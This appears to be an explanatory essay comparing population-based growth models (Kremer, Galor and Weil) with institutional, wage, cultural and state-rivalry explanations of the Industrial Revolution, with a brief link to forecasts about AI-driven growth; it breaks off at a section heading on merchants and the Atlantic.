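# Did More Minds Cause the Industrial Revolution? Institutions, Wages, Culture and Rival States against Population-Based Accounts of Growth

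## What has to be explained

The Industrial Revolution was the change from an economy of farms and hand tools to one of machines, coal and factories. It began in Britain, and historians usually date it from about 1760 to somewhere between 1830 and 1850. Economists are less interested in the machines than in the sustained rise in average incomes that followed, first in Britain and then in one country after another. World output per head grew by 1,271% between 1820 and 2020, to nearly fourteen times its starting level, according to the Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024).

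Scholars still disagree about the cause. The main accounts are these:

- **Population:** more people have more ideas, better techniques feed more people, and growth speeds up (Michael Kremer's 1993 model is the best-known version).
- **Institutions:** secure property and limited government made it worthwhile to invest and invent in Britain.
- **Wages and energy:** labor was dear and coal cheap in Britain, so labor-saving machines paid there first (Robert Allen).
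- **Culture:** the Enlightenment brought science and craft together in a society open to new ideas (Joel Mokyr).
- **Rival states:** Europe's division into many competing states spurred innovation (Eric Jones).

The answer matters for forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI). Some forecasters argue that AI systems able to do research would speed growth up again by adding a vast number of new minds. If institutions, wages, culture or rivalry between states were the main causes of the Industrial Revolution, extra minds alone may raise growth much less than these forecasters expect.

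### Incomes and population before 1750

For most of recorded history, the world's population grew without people becoming much richer. The usual rough estimates put it at about 200 million two thousand years ago and around 750 million in 1750. *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' popular account of that year's economics prize, finds almost no overall growth in income per head in Britain and Sweden from 1300 to 1700, though those centuries included the printing press and Newton's laws of motion.

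Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, offered an explanation in 1798. Economists now call an economy Malthusian when better technology mostly ends up supporting more people, not lastingly higher incomes. Two features produce this result. Land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less to the harvest than the one before, and people with more to live on raise more surviving children. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, write income per worker as

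y = (AX/L)^α

where A is the level of technology, X the amount of land, L the number of workers, and α a number between 0 and 1 that is larger the more land matters to output. The number of surviving children per adult rises in proportion to y.

Suppose a valley has 100 workers, AX is 100 and α is one half. The model gives every child a single parent, and we choose units so that at an income of 1 each adult raises one child who survives to working age. Income is then 1 and the population stays constant. Now a better plough doubles A.

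1. The same 100 workers earn √(200/100), or 1.41 each. Everyone is 41% richer.
2. At that income the 100 workers raise 141 children. When those 141 work the same land, each earns only 1.19, which is still enough for the population to grow. The next generation has 168 workers earning 1.09, and the process runs on until 200 workers earn 1 each.

Technology and population have both doubled, but people live no better than their ancestors did before the plough. After the Black Death of 1348–50, survivors had more land each and higher incomes, but in the model those gains disappear as the population recovers. The plough example includes only one improvement, though. Incomes would keep rising if technology kept improving faster than the population grew.

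Ashraf and Galor tested the theory on countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. They needed a measure of technology that population had not caused, so they used how early each region took up farming, which depended on the wild plants and animals that happened to live there. Places with better technology or land had denser populations but not detectably higher incomes. The estimated effects on income were about a tenth the size of those on density. The result for population is more secure than the result for income, because estimates of income in the year 1 are very rough and a real effect could easily go undetected.

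Three snapshots centuries apart would also miss much of what happened between them. The historical sociologist Jack Goldstone (*Journal of World History*, 2002) called periods when population and living standards rose together, towns grew and techniques improved "efflorescences". Medieval Europe, Golden Age Holland and Qing China all had them, but none led to an industrial society. Italy and Spain had shorter booms between 1270 and 1870, most of which ended in reversals that lasted a decade or more. The Malthusian economy therefore describes fairly well where pre-industrial societies ended up over many centuries, but it poorly describes what a person in Amsterdam in 1650 had seen in their lifetime.

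### What changed in Britain

Cotton spinning is the most famous case. James Hargreaves invented the spinning jenny, which let one person spin many threads at once, in the mid-1760s. Richard Arkwright's water-frame followed later that decade, and Samuel Crompton's mule in about 1779. Arkwright reckoned in 1784 that England had roughly 350,000 machine spindles. *After the great inventions* (Maw, Solar and colleagues, 2022) compares that figure with contemporary estimates of 4.7 million for Britain in 1811 and 17.5 million for the United Kingdom in 1845. It also uses 1,465 newspaper advertisements for spinning machinery from 1780 to 1835 to trace how the machines grew. It concludes that the first move from hand to machine spinning raised productivity less than historians had thought. Larger gains came afterwards, as mill owners installed bigger and faster machines that needed fewer workers.

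Steam power took longer to spread. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 pumped water out of mines, and James Watt patented a much better engine in 1769. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts 2003) reports from earlier research that steam only caught up with water power in 1830, when each supplied about 160,000 horsepower. By 1870 steam supplied nine times as much power as water. The delay occurred because early engines burned too much coal to compete with water wheels in most places. Watt's engine needed less than half as much coal as Newcomen's for the same power, and the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century needed about a sixth as much. Crafts calculates that steam added only 0.01 to 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker before 1830. Its contribution peaked at 0.38 points a year between 1850 and 1870, when railways accounted for most of it.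 Explaining why Britain got the steam engine is therefore not enough to explain British growth before 1830.

The main change in ironmaking was from charcoal to coal. British ironmasters first smelted ore with coke (baked coal) in 1709, and in 1784 Henry Cort patented puddling, a way of turning brittle pig iron into workable bar iron in a coal-fired furnace.

Clark (2004) estimates in *The British Industrial Revolution, 1760-1860* that in the roughly eighty years after 1780, Britain's population nearly tripled and average income more than doubled, while farming fell from just under half of national output to just under a fifth. In a Malthusian economy, a population that grew that much on the same land would have become poorer.

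Economists use growth accounting to find the sources of such growth. They take the growth of output and subtract the parts due to more land, labor and capital (machines, buildings). The remainder is growth in total factor productivity (TFP). Crafts's accounts for Britain leave out land and give capital a weight of 0.4 and labor 0.6. The last column below shows the growth of the workforce, calculated by dividing his figure for labor's contribution by 0.6.

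| Period | Output growth (% a year) | Due to capital | Due to labor | TFP growth | Growth of output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1780 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.00 | about 0 |
| 1780–1831 | 1.7 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.30 | about 0.4 |
| 1831–1873 | 2.4 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 | about 1.2 |

These modest numbers imply that output per worker rose by about two-thirds between 1780 and 1860, noticeably less than Clark's doubling of income. Scholars also disagree about when English productivity began to grow. And because TFP is the growth left over after accounting for capital and labor, it reflects better-run workshops and any errors in measuring capital or labor, as well as better machines.

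Income per head in Britain and Sweden has kept rising, by around 1.5% a year over the past two centuries, a rate that doubles it every 47 years.

*Why and where did modern economic growth begin?* (Goldstone, 2015) follows the historian Peer Vries in defining what has to be explained as a sustained acceleration in income per head, through innovations across energy, materials, transport, industrial processes and the organization of both production and government. By this definition, a theory that explains only cotton mills is incomplete, because it leaves out innovations such as the seed drill of 1701 and the crucible steel of 1740, which Goldstone lists among the British breakthroughs of those decades.

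### Ideas, institutions and births

Ideas are non-rival, meaning that any number of people can use the same idea at once without using it up. Only one spinner at a time can work a particular spinning jenny, but every carpenter in Lancashire could build one from the same design. Land is rival, because a field that feeds one family cannot also feed another. An extra person therefore makes everyone else poorer by taking a share of the land, but may also have an idea that could make them all richer. Population-based accounts depend on the benefit of an idea growing with the number of people who can share it.

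Even a non-rival idea may not be available to everyone. A patent or a trade secret can keep others from using it, and before cheap print and travel, most people never heard of most inventions.

Institutions are the rules and organizations, formal or informal, that shape what people gain or lose by investing, inventing and trading. Patent law and a guild's power to forbid a new machine are both examples. The term does not mean free markets. Goldstone points out that Britain industrialized behind high tariffs, with chartered trading monopolies and the heaviest taxes known until then.

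The demographic transition is the change after which richer societies have fewer children, so higher output no longer raises population. It removes the second step of the valley example. *Culture and the Great Escape* treats this as a separate requirement from faster innovation, arguing that growth could last only if births stayed low even when wages rose. Britain fits only in part. Its birth rate did not begin its long fall until the 1870s, so in the early decades incomes rose because output grew faster than the population, which was itself growing fast. Lower fertility can better explain why the gains lasted than how they started.

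### Why it began, why in Britain, why it lasted

"What caused the Industrial Revolution?" runs together three questions that may have different answers.

One question is why sustained growth began at all after thousands of years without it. It concerns humanity as a whole, so it can be answered without mentioning any particular country. If knowledge accumulated faster as the world's population grew, a breakthrough somewhere may have become likely by the eighteenth or nineteenth century.

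Another question is why the Industrial Revolution happened in Britain. In 1700 Britain had about a third as many people as France and a tiny fraction of China's population. An answer has to name something that Britain had and other places lacked. Goldstone complains that theories built on global population growth don't explain why Britain or Europe came first. He is right, but they might still explain why growth began at all.

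The remaining question is why growth did not fade, as the efflorescences had. In the Academy's summary, Mokyr argues that earlier improvements soon ran out because inventors knew that a technique worked but not why. Goldstone's 2002 article points to engines that drew power from fossil fuels and to the use of experimental science by craftsmen and entrepreneurs who had learned its basic principles. Broadberry and Wallis (2025), in *Growing, Shrinking, and Long-Run Economic Performance*, find that economies did better in the long run mainly because they shrank less often and less severely, rather than because they grew faster in good years. If so, part of what has to be explained is how some countries stopped losing their gains, and a theory about the supply of inventions may not help much with that.

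### Necessary conditions, sufficient conditions and triggers

Many disputes in this field come from confusing different kinds of cause. A necessary condition is one that an event could not have happened without. A sufficient condition guarantees the event. A trigger sets it off at a particular moment, once everything else is in place. For a house fire, oxygen is necessary and a dropped cigarette may be the trigger. The cigarette is not necessary, since a faulty wire could also have started the fire, and it is not sufficient, since most dropped cigarettes don't start fires.

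Evidence that a cause was not sufficient can leave open whether it was necessary. China had many more people than Britain and did not industrialize first, so a large population cannot have been sufficient. But the world might still have needed that many people before anyone built a steam engine. Goldstone argues similarly against the theory of rival states, noting that south and southeast Asia also had many kingdoms that fought each other for centuries without industrializing. This is evidence against rivalry as a sufficient cause, but it is little help in judging whether Europe could have industrialized without it.

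Some claims fit none of the three. One is the claim, usual in population models, that more people make technology advance faster. Such a cause can be strong or weak, so the useful questions are how much it contributed and whether other causes could cancel it out.

Goldstone doubts that any short list of necessary and sufficient conditions can explain the Industrial Revolution. His own long list includes a culture that valued innovation, rules that let entrepreneurs profit from their inventions, artisans who could build delicate machinery, manageable labor, protective tariffs, and a knowledge of atmospheric pressure that had spread to ordinary mechanics. He argues that only eighteenth-century Britain had all of them at once. He may be right, but the claim is hard to test because industrialization began independently only once, and the countries that followed could copy British machines and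 hire British mechanics. Without a second case for comparison, any feature peculiar to Britain in 1760 will look necessary.

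## More people, more ideas: the population account

Suppose one person in a million has a useful idea in any given year. A world of 200 million people then gets 200 ideas a year, and a world of 800 million gets 800. Because ideas are non-rival, everyone in the larger world can use all 800. The economist Simon Kuznets argued in 1960 that a larger population speeds up technology because it contains more potential inventors, and Julian Simon made the same argument in books of 1977 and 1981. Kuznets also thought that each person invents more when there are more people around, since so much innovation happens in cities, where people can specialize and swap ideas.

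In 1965 the economist Ester Boserup proposed a different link between population and technology. She argued that crowding causes hardship, and that people take up new techniques when the old ones can no longer feed them. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, objected that if hardship drove invention, people should invent less as they get richer, but incomes and the pace of invention have mostly risen together. He sided with Kuznets and Simon, and turned their idea into a model that he could test on a million years of population estimates.

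### The model

Total output Y depends on the level of technology A, the number of people p and the amount of land T:

Y = A p^α T^(1−α)

Here α is the weight of labor and 1 − α is the weight of land, whereas in Ashraf and Galor's formula above, α was the weight of land. Kremer suggests one third as a generous estimate of land's weight. The argument then has four steps.

1. Land is fixed, so we can set T equal to 1. Dividing output by p gives income per person, y = A p^(α−1), which falls as the population grows.
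2. People multiply when income is above some level ȳ and dwindle when it is below. The population therefore settles where income equals ȳ, which happens at p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α)). With land's weight at a third, the exponent is 3, so technology that is 1% better supports about 3% more people.
3. Each person has the same chance of inventing something however many others there are, and each invention raises A by the same percentage. Technology therefore grows at the rate g × p, where g is research productivity, the advance each person contributes.
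4. Population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology (step 2), and technology grows at g × p (step 3). So population grows at the rate [g/(1−α)] × p.

The population's growth rate is thus proportional to its size, which makes growth much faster than exponential growth, where the rate is constant. Under step 4, a world of 200 million people growing at 0.1% a year needs 500 years to reach 400 million. By then it is growing at 0.2%, so the next doubling takes 250 years and the one after that 125. Since each doubling takes half as long as the last, the population would become infinite after 1,000 years. In 1960 three engineers, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, fitted a similar equation to world population and concluded, presumably in jest, that it would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. Kremer's fuller version avoids this result because births eventually fall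 as people get richer.

The population in the model is all the people who can learn from one another, however slowly. The model therefore doesn't imply that a populous country will be richer or more inventive than its neighbors. Kremer's example is Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but could use techniques from all over the world.

### A million years of estimates

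Kremer compared 37 periods between 1,000,000 BC and 1990 and found that larger populations grew faster. Each extra billion people was associated with 0.524 percentage points more population growth a year. If technology advanced at a pace unrelated to population, large populations would grow no faster than small ones. The fitted line passes almost exactly through zero, as the model requires, and population size accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates. The table applies his coefficient to some of his own figures.

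| Start of period | World population (millions) | Growth the line gives (% a year) | Growth in the estimates (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 1200 | 360 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| 1600 | 545 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| 1750 | 720 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 1850 | 1,200 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 1.58 | 2.02 |
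| 1980 | 4,450 | 2.33 | 1.81 |

The line comes fairly close for 1750, just before the Industrial Revolution, but fails badly for 1200 and 1600, when the estimates show no growth. Kremer attributes the first failure to the Mongol conquests, during which China's population fell from 115 million to 86 million, and the second to the Thirty Years' War and the collapse of the Ming dynasty. These explanations are reasonable, since a theory of invention can't be expected to predict wars, but they also mean the line is a poor guide to any single century.

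The line's errors for the ancient periods are harder to excuse. From 5000 BC to 200 BC, the estimated growth rates are between two and a half and nineteen times what the line predicts. These errors hardly affect the 92% of variation explained, because the rates are all tiny and the twentieth century, with its huge populations and fast growth, dominates the fit. When Kremer gave more weight to the longer, mostly earlier periods, the coefficient barely changed, to 0.504, but population size accounted for only 62% of the variation.

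Most of these figures come from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), which Ashraf and Galor's test also used. *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane 2021) shows how little evidence supports many of the atlas's numbers. The atlas gives figures for Burma from 400 BC, although the earliest evidence it cites is a count of houses in 1783. McEvedy and Jones preferred their total for the year 1 partly because it fit a smoothly rising curve better. They also inferred many populations from the kind of economy they thought a place had.

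Kremer had foreseen part of this problem. He argued that if the compilers filled gaps with an exponential curve, they built in a constant growth rate, which would hide any acceleration. His argument doesn't address population figures inferred from the economy, which are partly judgments about technology. He also got similar results from three other sets of estimates, but these are a weaker check than they appear because, as Guinnane points out, McEvedy and Jones drew on earlier estimates and deliberately kept their world totals close to them.

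Population growth sped up enormously as the world filled, and this finding holds even if the early data are very bad. Kremer puts the population in 10,000 BC at 4 million. If it was anywhere between 1 million and 20 million, growth from then to the year 1 still averaged only 0.02% to 0.05% a year, roughly a tenth or less of the rate after 1750. The claim that the growth rate rose in strict proportion to population is much less secure.

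### Regions separated by rising seas

Kremer couldn't use world totals to separate the effect of population from the effect of anything else that rose over the same millennia, so he compared regions that had lost contact with one another. When the ice caps melted, around 10,000 BC, the sea flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If each region began with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more inventors and their technology should have advanced faster.

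By 1500, the regions with more land had more advanced technology. The Old World ranked first, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had farming, cities and calendars, and then by mainland Australia, whose people were hunter-gatherers. The Tasmanians came next and lacked even the boomerang, the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles. On Flinders Island, the smallest of the five, the last inhabitants had died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Four regions can be ranked in 24 ways, so the chance that the four inhabited ones would line up by land area through luck is 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 if Flinders Island is included.

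Kremer also calculated how densely populated each region should have been. He chose the value of g/(1−α) that reproduces the Old World's density in 1500 and applied it to the other regions.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² in 1500 | People per km² in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 4.85 | 4.85 (matched by design) |
| Americas | 38.4 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
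| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The regions' ranking supports the theory far better than the quantities do. The model is about right for Australia and Tasmania, where it predicts that density should hardly have changed in 11,500 years. But it gives the Americas less than a sixth of the people they had, even though Kremer's estimate of the actual American population is at the low end of the range. He can raise the prediction to about 0.2 by assuming a larger population in 10,000 BC and treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region, but that is still much too low. Matching the Old World also requires a coefficient of 3.35 percentage points per billion people, more than six times the 0.524 from the world totals.

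Even the ranking is weak evidence. Using the 1-in-24 figure as evidence assumes that land area mattered only through population, but a larger landmass also has more kinds of wild plants and animals to domesticate, which Ashraf and Galor used to explain who took up farming early. Four or five regions are too few to separate the two effects.

Tasmania is the most disputed case, because its people seem to have lost techniques as well as failing to gain them. They once made bone tools and later stopped. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich explained this with a model in which most learners fall a little short of the expert they copy. Occasionally someone does better than the expert, which keeps the skill alive in a large group but happens too rarely in a small one. Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, reran the model under less generous assumptions and found that it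 largely held up. But *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) cites an archaeological review that found Tasmanians kept making more complex things than bone tools, including canoes and clothes. If so, there may have been no general decline to explain.

The 2019 paper also reports an experiment in which successive participants made paper planes. The planes flew farther over the generations when each person learned from one predecessor, but not when they learned from two or four, perhaps because several designs were too much to keep in mind. However, learning from four people instead of one is very different from living among millions. Surveys of real toolkits have also had mixed results. A study of island peoples in Oceania found more tools where there were more people, while a broader study of hunter-gatherers did not. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution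 in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013) found that larger populations of small-scale farmers and herders had more tools, even after accounting for the riskiness of their food supply.

### Measuring technology itself

Kremer used population as a proxy for technology over time instead of measuring inventions, on the Malthusian assumption that better technology leads to a larger population. That assumption is reasonable for 1200 but not for 1960, when medicine was cutting death rates in countries that had not invented it.

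In *Rise of the war machines*, Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021) measured technology directly by recording which of 46 military technologies each of 373 societies used, in 35 regions over almost 10,000 years. They then tested what predicted a region's level of military technology a century later. World population was a good predictor, as were the arrival of iron and cavalry and closeness to the Silk Routes, which linked the two ends of Eurasia. The size of the society itself made no detectable difference.

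We would expect this if techniques spread, as in the Belgian example, but the support is weaker than it looks. World population is the same for every region in a given century, so its apparent effect could come from anything else that rose worldwide, and Turchin and colleagues acknowledge that some related variable might predict better. Their data also count a borrowed crossbow the same as an invented one, so the results are better evidence of how weapons spread than of who invented them.

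### How much each extra mind adds

The simple model assumes that twice as many people make technology grow twice as fast. They might achieve less if inventors duplicate one another's work, or more if they help one another. Past discoveries may also make new ones easier or harder to find. To allow for all this, Kremer borrowed a more general equation from the economist Charles Jones:

yearly increase in A = g p^ψ A^φ

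The exponent ψ (psi) measures how strongly inventive output responds to the number of people, and φ (phi) measures how strongly it responds to existing technology. Both equal 1 in the simple model. In the general equation, population growth is proportional to population, p, raised to the power ψ − (1−α)(1−φ).

Kremer chose values for the two exponents, φ and ψ, to fit both historical and modern growth. Over most of history, the population growth rate was roughly proportional to population, so the power on population in that relationship must be about 1. In modern times, when population grows at a steady rate n, technology grows at ψn/(1−φ) in the model. He took TFP growth to be 2% a year and population growth in the most inventive economies to be 1%, which makes ψ twice as large as 1−φ. With land's weight at a third, these conditions give φ = 2/5 and ψ = 6/5.

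With these values, doubling the population multiplies inventive output by about 2.3. But doubling the level of technology while population stays the same cuts technology's growth rate by about a third, so progress slows unless the number of inventors keeps rising. The exact values are sensitive to the assumed rate of TFP growth. If it were 1% instead of 2%, the same two equations would give φ = −1/2 and ψ = 3/2, and past discoveries would make new ones harder to find.

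The equation also gives a reason to doubt a rival explanation, in which technological growth depends only on existing technology and not on the number of people. For that explanation to match the population record, φ would have to be about 4. The doubling of technology after the Second World War should then have made it grow eight times as fast, which plainly didn't happen. Kremer admits that φ could have been 4 for most of history and dropped recently, but it is hard to see why each discovery would have become so much less useful for making the next just as science became systematic.

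### Where institutions come in

In Kremer's model, institutions affect g, the amount each person contributes. He accepts that they may be the main reason some countries invent more than others, or one country speeds up for a while. Poverty can lower g too. He calculates that a sudden rise in population would slow technological progress only if a person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the cube of their income.

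He argues that such differences average out over thousands of years, provided that g varies independently of population. He gives no evidence for this condition, and it could easily fail. If institutions happened to improve as population grew, some of their effect would appear in the regression as an effect of population. If populous empires tended to stifle invention, the regression would understate the direct effect of population. And if larger populations led to better institutions, population would have contributed to growth, but through a different mechanism from the one in the model.

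British growth suggests that g did change. With land's weight at a third, the 0.524 coefficient implies that technology grew by about 0.16% a year in 1800, when the world had 900 million people, and by 0.21% in 1850. Crafts puts British TFP growth at 0.30% a year for 1780–1831 and 0.75% for 1831–1873, which is roughly two times and three and a half times as fast. A smaller weight for land would widen the gap. The comparison is rough, since TFP includes more than inventions and Britain was also adopting ideas from elsewhere. Still, world population growth doesn't seem nearly enough to explain the British acceleration, and Kremer thinks research productivity may have risen around 1800.

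### From more people to fewer births

Incomes can keep rising only if population growth stops absorbing the gains. Kremer gets this result partly by assuming, in his fuller model, that population growth rises with income at first and falls once people are rich enough. Galor and Weil (2000), in *Population, Technology, and Growth*, tried to explain the fall with a model in which population growth itself eventually causes it.

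In their model, parents divide their time between work and children. Children can learn all they need by watching their parents when techniques hardly change, so schooling is a waste of time. Faster change makes the parents' knowledge out of date, and educated children cope better with it. Parents therefore start to educate their children only once technology is advancing faster than some threshold.

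Suppose parents spend 30% of their time on children, and a child without schooling takes up 15% of a parent's time. Each adult can then raise two children. If schooling adds 5% per child, each adult can raise only one and a half. If it adds 15%, each can raise only one, and the population stops growing, because the model again gives every child a single parent.

Galor and Weil combine this with the idea that both numbers and education speed up technology, and the economy passes through three stages:

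- **Malthusian:** the population is small, technology creeps forward and nobody pays for schooling. More people slowly make for faster progress.
- **Post-Malthusian:** progress crosses the threshold and parents begin to educate their children, which speeds it up further. But families are still poor enough to spend part of their extra income on having more children, so population and income rise together.
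- **Modern growth:** families are no longer near subsistence, so higher incomes stop adding to births while schooling goes on reducing them. Population growth falls and income per head rises quickly.

The English record broadly fits this account. Average schooling rose from 2.3 years for people born in 1801–05 to 5.2 for those born in 1852–56 and 9.1 for those born around 1900. Births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 fell from 153.6 a year in the 1870s to 109.0 in 1901–10. According to *From Malthusian Disequilibrium to the Post-Malthusian Era*, the German economy in the fifty years before 1871 also behaved like the middle stage, with technology and population rising together, though that pattern doesn't show which drove the other.

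Education spread too late to explain how the Industrial Revolution began, though. The people who built and ran the first cotton mills grew up before schooling had risen much, and Galor and Weil accept that parts of the revolution reduced the need for skill in the long run.

The model also allows for other causes. At intermediate population sizes, the economy can settle into either stagnation without schooling or fast growth with it, and a lucky shock to technology or education could move it from stagnation to growth early. Galor and Weil mention this possibility but don't pursue it. They add that differences in culture or policy would affect how soon a country escaped stagnation. In the terms used earlier, institutions or culture could be the trigger, while a growing population would make escape inevitable.

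That certainty depends on the assumption that schooling is worthwhile when technology is changing fast. Galor and Weil point out that if schooling were instead worthwhile when technology was advanced, the takeoff would come eventually even if the population never grew. They prefer their own version because the alternative would mean that new technology had favored skilled workers throughout history, which they doubt.

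## Secure property and limited government

Kremer treats institutions as one influence on how much each person invents, but many economists think they were the decisive one. They argue that England had plenty of clever people before the eighteenth century, but that people had little reason to invest money or develop ideas while someone more powerful could take the proceeds. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson make the boldest version of this argument in *Why Nations Fail* (2012). The essay *1689 uncovering the world new institutionalism created* quotes and criticizes a passage in which they attribute the Industrial Revolution to England's "uniquely inclusive economic institutions". They trace these institutions to the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when William of Orange replaced James II on the throne and Parliament gained lasting control over taxes and law.

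### Promises that a king can break

Suppose a clothier could spend £100 on a mill that would earn £10 a year, or lend the money safely at 6%. The mill is the better choice. Now suppose the king has a one-in-twenty chance of seizing the mill each year. That risk costs the clothier £5 a year on average, which leaves about £5 from the mill, so he lends the money instead. The king also loses the tax he could have collected on the mill. He would gladly promise not to seize it, but the clothier knows that once the mill is built, the king could gain by breaking his promise. Economists call this a commitment problem. Even an honest king has it if his subjects can't tell that he is honest. An inventor deciding whether to spend ten years on a machine faces the same risk.

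North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argue that the Revolution of 1688 solved this problem in England. A king has some reason to repay his lenders, because he may find it hard to borrow again if he doesn't. But future loans matter little to a king who may lose his throne in this year's war. In 1617 James I borrowed nearly £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. When the year was up, he paid the interest but made the lenders renew the loan. The Crown then paid no interest for several years, cut the rate to 8% in 1624, and repaid the loan only in 1628. In 1672 Charles II suspended payment on more than £1 million of debt.

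After 1688 the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of its loans, and Parliament represented the sort of people who lent to the Crown. Each new long-term loan came with a tax set aside to pay its interest. The Bank of England, founded in 1694, handled the government's loans and could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's approval.

Parliament might have started confiscating property itself. North and Weingast think it didn't because plunder now required too many people to cooperate. The Crown had to propose any spending, Parliament had to approve it, and independent courts could still enforce contracts against the government. The merchants and landowners who dominated Parliament also didn't want to build an administration that might interfere with their own businesses.

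Lenders responded quickly, as these figures from North and Weingast show.

| Year | Government spending (£ million) | Government debt (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1688 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 1697 | 7.9 | 16.7 |
| 1714 | 6.2 | 36.2 |
| 1720 | 6.0 | 54.0 |
| 1750 | 7.2 | 78.0 |

In nine years, government debt rose from 2 or 3% of national income to about 40%. Interest on new long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to between 6 and 8% at the end of the decade and 3% in the 1730s. A government that borrows much more would normally have to pay a higher rate, so North and Weingast infer that lenders had come to think default far less likely.

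Private finance grew as well. Yearly trade in one class of short-term securities rose from £300,000 in the early 1690s to £11 million in the early 1710s. North and Weingast take this as a sign that private property had become safer, though they admit that data on the wider economy are too sparse for a proper test. This is the weakest step in their argument, because lenders could trust a loan backed by a particular tax even if private property, such as a mill, was no safer than before.

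### Interest rates and land prices

Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt*, studied the same market over a century and reached a different conclusion. British interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688, partly because of wars and instability. They also moved with Dutch rates, which an English constitution can't explain. Britain paid no less interest than European countries that protected property less well.

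The 14% starting point is also misleading. North and Weingast's own list of loans includes two from March 1694, one at 14% and one at 8%. Confidence in the government can't have changed that much within a month, so the gap must reflect differences between the loans. Rates had also been falling long before the Revolution. Sussman found in *The Financial Development of London in the 17th Century Revisited* that the interest rate London's city government paid on its debts fell by 3.5 percentage points over the seventeenth century, mostly in step with rates in Amsterdam.

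Defenders of North and Weingast can reply that the amount borrowed matters more than the rate. The early Stuarts had to force people to lend them £100,000, so borrowing £16 million in nine years was a real change whatever the interest rate. We would also expect rates to fall slowly if lenders needed time to trust the new arrangement, especially while the exiled Stuarts might return and disown its debts. But neither reply explains why governments with weaker limits on their power could borrow at similarly low rates.

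Government debt is only indirect evidence about private property, so in 1996 Gregory Clark looked at land. If a field brings in £5 a year and buyers want a 5% return, it sells for £100. If they also fear a 1% chance each year that someone will confiscate it, they want 6% and pay only £83. If 1688 had removed such a fear, land prices should have jumped relative to rents. Clark found no jump in his data on land sales to charities, where the rate of return stayed stable through the upheavals of the seventeenth century and on to 1749. His method can detect insecurity, since it shows a clear effect on the price of the royal estates that Parliament sold in 1650, presumably because buyers feared that a restored king would take them back.

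Bottomley (2023), in *Institutional Change and Property Rights before the Industrial Revolution*, gives three reasons to distrust these data. Robbing charities did kings serious political damage, so charity land was safer than most. An earlier study of private sales between 1650 and 1814 did find land prices rising relative to income. And charities had no heirs, so they escaped the payments that other owners owed the Crown when land was inherited.

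The worst of these was wardship. When someone who held land by an old military tenure died leaving a child as heir, the Crown took custody of the child and of part of the estate, and usually sold both rights to a courtier. Bottomley finds that land liable to wardship sold for 10% less than other land. This is good evidence that English property was less secure under the early Stuarts than Clark's figures suggest. However, Parliament abolished the Court of Wards in 1646 and confirmed the abolition in 1660, so this improvement came decades before the Glorious Revolution.

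### Secure property without growth

The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey objects that English property had been secure for centuries by 1688, so its security can't explain why growth sped up in the eighteenth century. *Institutions*, a chapter of Clark's *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), supports this with evidence from medieval England. The real price of farmland hardly changed from decade to decade between 1200 and 1349, despite several armed conflicts between kings and barons. Near Ghent, by contrast, land lost more than four fifths of its value when the Dutch revolt reached the district in the 1580s. English taxes before 1688, including Church taxes, typically took less than 6% of income. Markets for goods, labor and land were mostly free.

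Clark then scored England in 1300 and in 2000 on twelve criteria of the kind the World Bank applies to poor countries today. Medieval England did better on five and equally well on five, yet its technology overall advanced little or not at all between 1200 and 1500. The Dutch Republic, a later example, had secure property, cheap credit and a government run by merchants, but it did not industrialize early.

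These cases show that secure property was not sufficient. North and Weingast claim only that it was necessary, and they concede that England might have grown under the Stuarts too, though more slowly. Clark's scoring also leaves room for their argument. He was unsure about medieval England on two criteria, and one of them, whether it rewarded people for creating knowledge, matters most for invention. He accepts that institutions might have failed on this criterion, but argues that productivity growth sped up before the rewards for innovation had improved much.

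The most visible effect of 1688 was a bigger state. Government spending averaged 2.2% of national income between 1600 and 1688 and soon afterwards passed 10%, and nearly all of the increase went on war. In this debate, "limited government" means a government that cannot act arbitrarily but may still tax heavily. Hodgson (2016), in *1688 and all that*, argues that the real changes after 1689 were in administration, taxation and finance, and that property was about as secure as before. Murrell (2009), in *Design and Evolution in Institutional Development*, likewise calls the English Bill of Rights insignificant. He contrasts North and Weingast's view that the constitution was deliberately designed with Friedrich Hayek's view that the settlement mostly summed up what had already developed.

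### Merchants and the Atlantic

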